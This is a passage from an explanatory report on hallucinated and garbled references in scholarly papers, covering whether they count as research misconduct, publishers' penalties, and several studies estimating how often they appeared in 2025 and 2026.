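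The dental journal acted fairly quickly compared with how publishers handled the affected papers in Topaz's analysis. They had taken no action on more than 98% of those papers when his team checked in February 2026.

### Can a false reference be research misconduct?

Resnik and Hosseini argue that a false reference can count as misconduct, but only in certain kinds of research. They used to think otherwise. They base their argument on US federal policy, which defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism and excludes honest error. To find misconduct, an institution must show that the behaviour departed significantly from accepted practice and that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. It must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not.

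Fabrication means making up data or results, so the argument depends on whether a reference can be data. The US government has defined research data as recorded factual material that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate findings. Most references don't meet this definition because they give credit, provide background or justify a method. But researchers who write review articles or do bibliometric research, which measures patterns in publications, are studying the published literature itself.

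Resnik and Hosseini imagine a review of a drug's side effects that reports a particular reaction in 5 of 100 articles, but a chatbot invented all five articles. The finding has no real evidence behind it, much as if a doctor had invented five patients. In their second example, a study measures growth in the average number of authors per article, and some of the articles it counts do not exist.

The researcher in these examples may not have meant to deceive anyone, so the case for misconduct depends on recklessness. US rules from 2024 define this as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini argue that the risk of hallucination is now well known, and that a researcher who uses a chatbot's output without checking it is indifferent to that risk. They acknowledge that institutions have rarely found misconduct based on recklessness alone.

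They respond to the objection that this stretches a definition written long before chatbots by saying that they are applying an existing rule to a new technology. They also address the concern that universities could face a great many allegations, saying that they are not asking anyone to audit old papers and that their argument covers only references that serve as data.

Their use of a European definition is less convincing. They quote a 2019 EU directive as similar to the US wording, but it defines research data as documents "other than scientific publications", which would exclude published articles. They could reasonably reply that the data in a review are the reviewer's notes on what each article reported, but they do not address the point.

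Journals may not be the right bodies to decide such cases. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that institutions have to judge that intent. PLOS therefore does not automatically classify fabricated references as misconduct. Her standard is stricter than the US policy, under which recklessness is enough.

Entry 11 does not meet Resnik and Hosseini's conditions. The preprint exists, so nobody fabricated a work, and the reference supplied background in an introduction, not data. Duane also says the team checked ChatGPT's suggestions, and an institution would need evidence against this to show indifference. The US policy would not normally apply to researchers in Dublin and London. Resnik and Hosseini treat wrong details and misused sources as poor scholarship, not misconduct.

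Other references in the dental paper are closer to data. Entry 1 is the 2024 article from which the authors took their test figures and their spreadsheet benchmark. If that article did not exist, readers could not trace where the comparison came from. The websites that ChatGPT recommended in the first test were results of the experiment. If one of them had been imaginary, the authors could correctly have reported it as something ChatGPT produced, as long as they told readers it was false.

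### What penalties do authors face?

Publishers vary widely in how they treat a hallucinated reference they find before publication. Naddaf and Quill collected most of the policies below, and Taylor & Francis gave Retraction Watch further details. The information about the arXiv ban comes from *Citation manipulation is on the rise*, an article on the website of ALPSP, a trade association for scholarly publishers.

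| Publisher, editor or archive | Response |
|---|---|
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |
| Sage | May reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the conclusions are safe and there is no sign of wider misconduct |
| Taylor & Francis | The same, but usually rejects if more than a small proportion of references are affected or the paper's integrity suffers |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
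| Alison Johnston, *Review of International Political Economy* | Bars the authors from resubmitting the work to the journal |
| arXiv | Bans the researchers from posting for one year |

Johnston is stricter than Taylor & Francis, which publishes her journal, but her ban applies only to the manuscript, so the authors can send it to another journal, with or without correcting it. The arXiv ban stops authors from posting anything there for a year, which could be a heavy penalty in fields where researchers share almost everything on arXiv first.

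Some penalties outside publishing are harsher. Resnik and Hosseini note that US judges have fined lawyers for submitting invented case citations, and that law firms have fired some of those lawyers. The US National Institutes of Health has said it may refer improper AI use in a funded grant to the federal Office of Research Integrity. Resnik and Hosseini think research institutions should set the penalties for researchers, in proportion to the nature, degree and frequency of the offence.

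If a publisher had found entry 11 before publication, it could have done anything from asking about the reference to rejecting the submission. Because the reference was found after publication, the result was a correction. Under its policies, Springer Nature similarly withdraws submissions for a fault that it sometimes only corrects in published papers. One practical reason is that authors can repair a rejected manuscript and submit it elsewhere, while a retraction stays on their record. Even so, authors whose false references get past the checks can end up better off than those whose references are caught before publication.

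The arXiv rule requires "incontrovertible" signs that researchers did not check an AI's output, such as fabricated references or leftover chatbot comments. A garbled entry might not be enough, because people also write down the wrong journal. An admission like Duane's would make the case much stronger. If penalties depend on proof that AI was involved, authors will have a reason to keep quiet about how a false reference got into their paper, and editors need that information to decide what else to check.

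## How common are references like this?

Non-existent references are rare but quickly becoming more common. Counts for 2025 range from about one affected paper in 460 in biomedicine to one in 27 at some computer science conferences. Nobody has a comparable figure for garbled references, and most of these counts would have left out the reference to Cabanac.

### Three estimates for 2025

Naddaf and Quill based their estimate on more than 4,000 publications from 2025. Grounded AI drew them at random from Crossref and Europe PMC, an archive of open-access biomedical research. It took equal numbers per month from Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley. The sample covered all subjects and included book chapters and conference papers.

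The company's software gave each publication a risk score. The score depended on how many references had serious faults and how likely it was that an AI had caused them. To learn which faults are typical of AI, the company had two models write 20,000 artificial papers. *Nature*'s news team then checked the 100 highest-scoring publications by hand and found apparently non-existent works in the reference lists of 65. If the same rate holds for the 7 million or so scholarly publications of 2025, the arithmetic is:

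65 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 1.6%

1.625% × 7,000,000 ≈ 114,000

Naddaf and Quill give this as "more than 110,000" and call it a rough estimate. The sample had only 65 affected publications, so even if chance were the only source of error, the true figure could be anywhere from about 86,000 to 141,000.

The estimate is probably too low. The reporters checked only 100 publications, and the software had found some risk of hallucinated references in a few hundred more. Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science, a research data company, pointed out that smaller publishers have fewer resources for checking references than the five in the sample. The estimate could be too high if some of the missing works exist but are very hard to find, although the reporters reduced this risk by leaving out 13 unclear cases. The five publishers also counted equally regardless of size, which could make the estimate too high or too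 low.

Maxim Topaz and four colleagues found a much lower rate in a much larger audit, published as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They scanned 2,471,758 papers that entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota, describes the method in *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). For each reference with an identifier, the software fetched the matching record and compared it with the printed details. If they differed, it searched for the work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The audit counted a reference as fabricated if it appeared in none of them, and as a "reference error" if the work was real but the identifier was wrong.

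The team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. (The Retraction Watch report has 4,406, probably because two digits were swapped.) About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because doctors use reviews to decide on treatments.

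When the audit's software flagged a reference as fabricated, it was right 91% of the time. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the team did not measure how many fabricated references the software missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked considerable detail about its methods.

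Zhao and colleagues used a statistical approach that does not label individual references as hallucinated. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives and searched for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, finding matches for 95.1%. They then used an LLM to remove entries that were not academic references and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. They found some of those in Google Scholar.

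Many of the remaining references were to real works missing from the databases, which papers also cited before chatbots. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the unmatched share up to late 2022 as the normal error rate and counted only the excess. By August 2025 the excess was 1.91% of references in SSRN, an archive for social science, law and the humanities. It was 0.39% in arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 0.21% in bioRxiv, the main archive for biology preprints. If the trend continued to December, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

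That total counts references, while *Nature*'s 110,000 counts publications, so the two are not directly comparable. The subtraction also assumes that ordinary errors stayed constant. If authors have started citing more material that databases miss, the excess will include some of those citations.

### Why is *Nature*'s rate seven times the *Lancet* rate?

One in 458 is 0.22%, and *Nature*'s 1.6% is about seven times that. Both figures are for 2025 and count papers with at least one reference to a work that doesn't seem to exist.

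The mix of fields explains part of the gap. *Nature*'s sample covered all subjects, and Zhao and colleagues found far higher rates in social science and computer science than in medicine. The two definitions are nearly the same, so they explain less of the gap. However, the *Lancet* team counted a work as real if Google Scholar listed it, and Google Scholar sometimes creates records for works that do not exist.

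The biggest difference is probably which references the two teams checked. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) explains that the *Lancet* team kept only references with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed index gives to each article it lists. That left 97.1 million of 125.6 million references. An invented article has no PubMed identifier, so the team could find a reference to one only if it carried another article's identifier.

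A commenter on the Retraction Watch report thinks that publishers' or PubMed Central's software usually adds these numbers, since few journals ask authors for them. If so, the audit mainly caught invented references that software had wrongly matched to real papers, and the most blatant ones were in the excluded 23%. The commenter also described a 2025 materials science article, not in PubMed, with at least nine apparently invented references, including one that listed "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" as authors.

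Zhao and colleagues' results support this explanation. They also studied PubMed Central, but they searched for references by title, whether or not the reference had an identifier. They estimated 8,140 hallucinated references there in August 2025 alone, about twice what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. The share of papers with at least one hallucinated reference had risen by at least 2 percentage points in every archive they studied. For biomedicine, this is close to *Nature*'s 1.6% and about nine times the *Lancet* figure. The *Lancet* audit is therefore good evidence that the problem is growing, but its rates are better treated as minimums.

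### Conferences and Dutch universities

Smaller studies have checked more of their references by hand. Sakai and colleagues examined 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared four supercomputing conferences before and after chatbots became common. The Dutch weekly magazine *De Groene Amsterdammer* and Utrecht University's Data School searched 136,471 open-access publications by researchers at Dutch universities. Veerbeek (2026) describes the method in *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles*, and Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology, gives the yearly rates in *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

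| Study | Earlier share of papers affected | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| Computational linguistics (Sakai and colleagues) | 0.28% in 2024 | 2.59% in 2025 |
| Supercomputing (Bienz and colleagues) | None in 2021 | 3.7% in 2025 (13 of 353) |
| Dutch universities (Veerbeek, Cursor) | 0.07% in 2023 (one in 1,400) | 0.5% in early 2026 (one in 200) |

The linguistics figures are a minimum, because Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the field's conferences. Even so, the rate reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the six meetings they covered.

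The supercomputing figure includes both real works with reworded titles and works that Bienz and colleagues could not trace. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but none of the papers' authors disclosed using it to generate references. In one paper, the authors disclosed only AI help with grammar, but a genuine reference had a web address ending in a tag that pointed to ChatGPT.

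The Dutch investigators found 748 non-existent references in 208 journal articles. Their cautious method must have missed others, for two reasons. First, they accepted any reference whose DOI existed, even if it led to a different work. Most of the non-existent references that GPT-4o wrote for Linardon and colleagues would have passed this test. Second, they checked an article by hand only if at least two of its references were untraceable. Of the 295 affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found, 123 had only one suspect reference, so a similar rule would have missed about 40% of them.

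Checking by hand was still essential. Veerbeek and his colleagues found that fewer than one in ten of the references they examined this way were non-existent. The others included works from before the internet, translated titles, unindexed conference papers and book chapters behind paywalls.

The most recent count, in *Testing Our Foundations* (September 2026), covers research on computing education. A manual check of 464 suspect references found 30 hallucinated ones in 14 papers. At SIGCSE TS, one of the field's conferences, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The 17 were in seven papers, so a single paper with several hallucinated references can change such small totals a great deal.

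### Would these studies have counted the Cabanac entry?

Most of the samples end before January 2026 or cover other fields, so they could not have included the dental paper. Their methods can still be applied to entry 11, which has a real title and authors but a false journal and a bad DOI:

| Study | Would it count entry 11? | Why? |
|---|---|---|
| Naddaf and Quill | Probably not | The software looks for wrong journals and DOIs, but a manual web search would find the preprint |
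| Topaz and colleagues | Almost certainly not | The entry probably has no PubMed identifier, and a search for the title would find a real work |
| Zhao and colleagues | Almost certainly not | They checked only whether the title exists |
| Sakai and colleagues | No | The entry mentions neither arXiv nor a linguistics conference, so nobody would have checked it |
| Bienz and colleagues | Unclear | The article is not in *Nature*, but its title is easy to find online |
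| Veerbeek | No | The title is traceable |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Possibly | It counts references with details that are verifiably made up, including one with a real title and false authors |

The dental paper falls within the period covered by the *Lancet* audit. The audit might have flagged a mismatch in entry 11 if software had attached the PubMed identifier of another article, such as *Nature*'s 2021 news item. But the team used AI to screen out harmless differences, such as informally shortened titles, and the entry would have counted as a reference error if any search had found the preprint.

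Entry 18 would give the opposite result in a search by title. Its link leads to a real survey, but its title matches no known work, so Zhao and colleagues would probably have counted it as unmatched. Yet a reader can reach the right paper from entry 18 in one click, while entry 11 lists a work as published in a journal that never accepted it. Searching by title is a practical way to check millions of references, but it does not measure how misleading each one is.

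We can therefore learn little from these studies about how common garbled references are. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they miss references with real titles but false details, though they cite another analysis suggesting that these are relatively few. Experiments with chatbots suggest the opposite. In Naser's tests, for example, distorted versions of real works were much more common than complete inventions. Authors may notice and remove some errors more often than others, so neither result shows how many garbled references reach print.

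Counting garbled references would also require a way to separate AI errors from human ones, since studies from before chatbots found mistakes in a quarter or more of references. In the Dutch investigation, Veerbeek and his colleagues found references in which only the title was badly wrong. They contacted several of the authors, learned that the causes were often technical, such as faults in reference management software, and left these cases out. A better method might be to compare the journal and DOI of each reference with the record for its title, then subtract the pre-2023 error rate, as Zhao and colleagues did for titles.

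Garbled references may become a larger share of false references as models improve. Bienz and colleagues tried to get ChatGPT 5 to invent a complete reference and failed every time, but its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. They expect completely invented references to disappear. Their test was informal, and other researchers have found that newer models still invent references. But if Bienz and colleagues are right, the number of non-existent references could fall while references like entry 11 continue to go unnoticed.

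### Does the rise show that AI is the cause?

People made up or mangled references before chatbots. *GhostCite* describes a computer security paper that cited "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper. *GhostCite* reports that a search of that conference's complete proceedings found no such paper. The conference that published the false reference took place in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

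Such cases cannot explain why several independent studies found a steep rise over the same few years. The *Lancet* team saw the sharpest increase from mid-2024 and attributed the timing to publication delays, since journals take 100 to 200 days to publish a submission. Delays can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, and three of their four archives hold preprints, which appear soon after submission. They suggest that chatbots with search and research functions, which arrived later, led more people to ask for references.

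Zhao and colleagues also compared hallucinated references with signs of AI writing in abstracts. arXiv subfields with more of these signs had more hallucinated references. The correlation was 0.44, a moderate link that accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. The same pattern held for individual papers, which makes it harder to attribute the result only to differences between fields. Nick Morley, a co-founder of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his team saw different types of faults in 2025 references than it had seen before LLMs spread.

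Paper mills are another possible cause. According to CIDRAP, the *Lancet* team found two people who were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria. The team also thought changes in which journals PubMed Central indexes might have contributed. But paper mills can use chatbots too, and wholly fake papers do not seem to account for most of the rise. In all four archives that Zhao and colleagues studied, the increase was much larger among papers with a few unmatched references than among papers where at least half were unmatched. One would expect this if many ordinary authors accepted a few chatbot suggestions without checking them.

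According to Cursor, several scientists whose work contained non-existent references told *De Groene Amsterdammer* that they had asked a chatbot an innocent question, such as whether they had overlooked an important source.

There is therefore strong evidence that AI caused most of the rise, but it does not show where any single reference came from. Sakai and colleagues warn against penalising authors for a hallucinated reference alone, because they may have copied it from a source they trusted. In the dental case, the evidence that a chatbot was involved comes from Duane's own statement.
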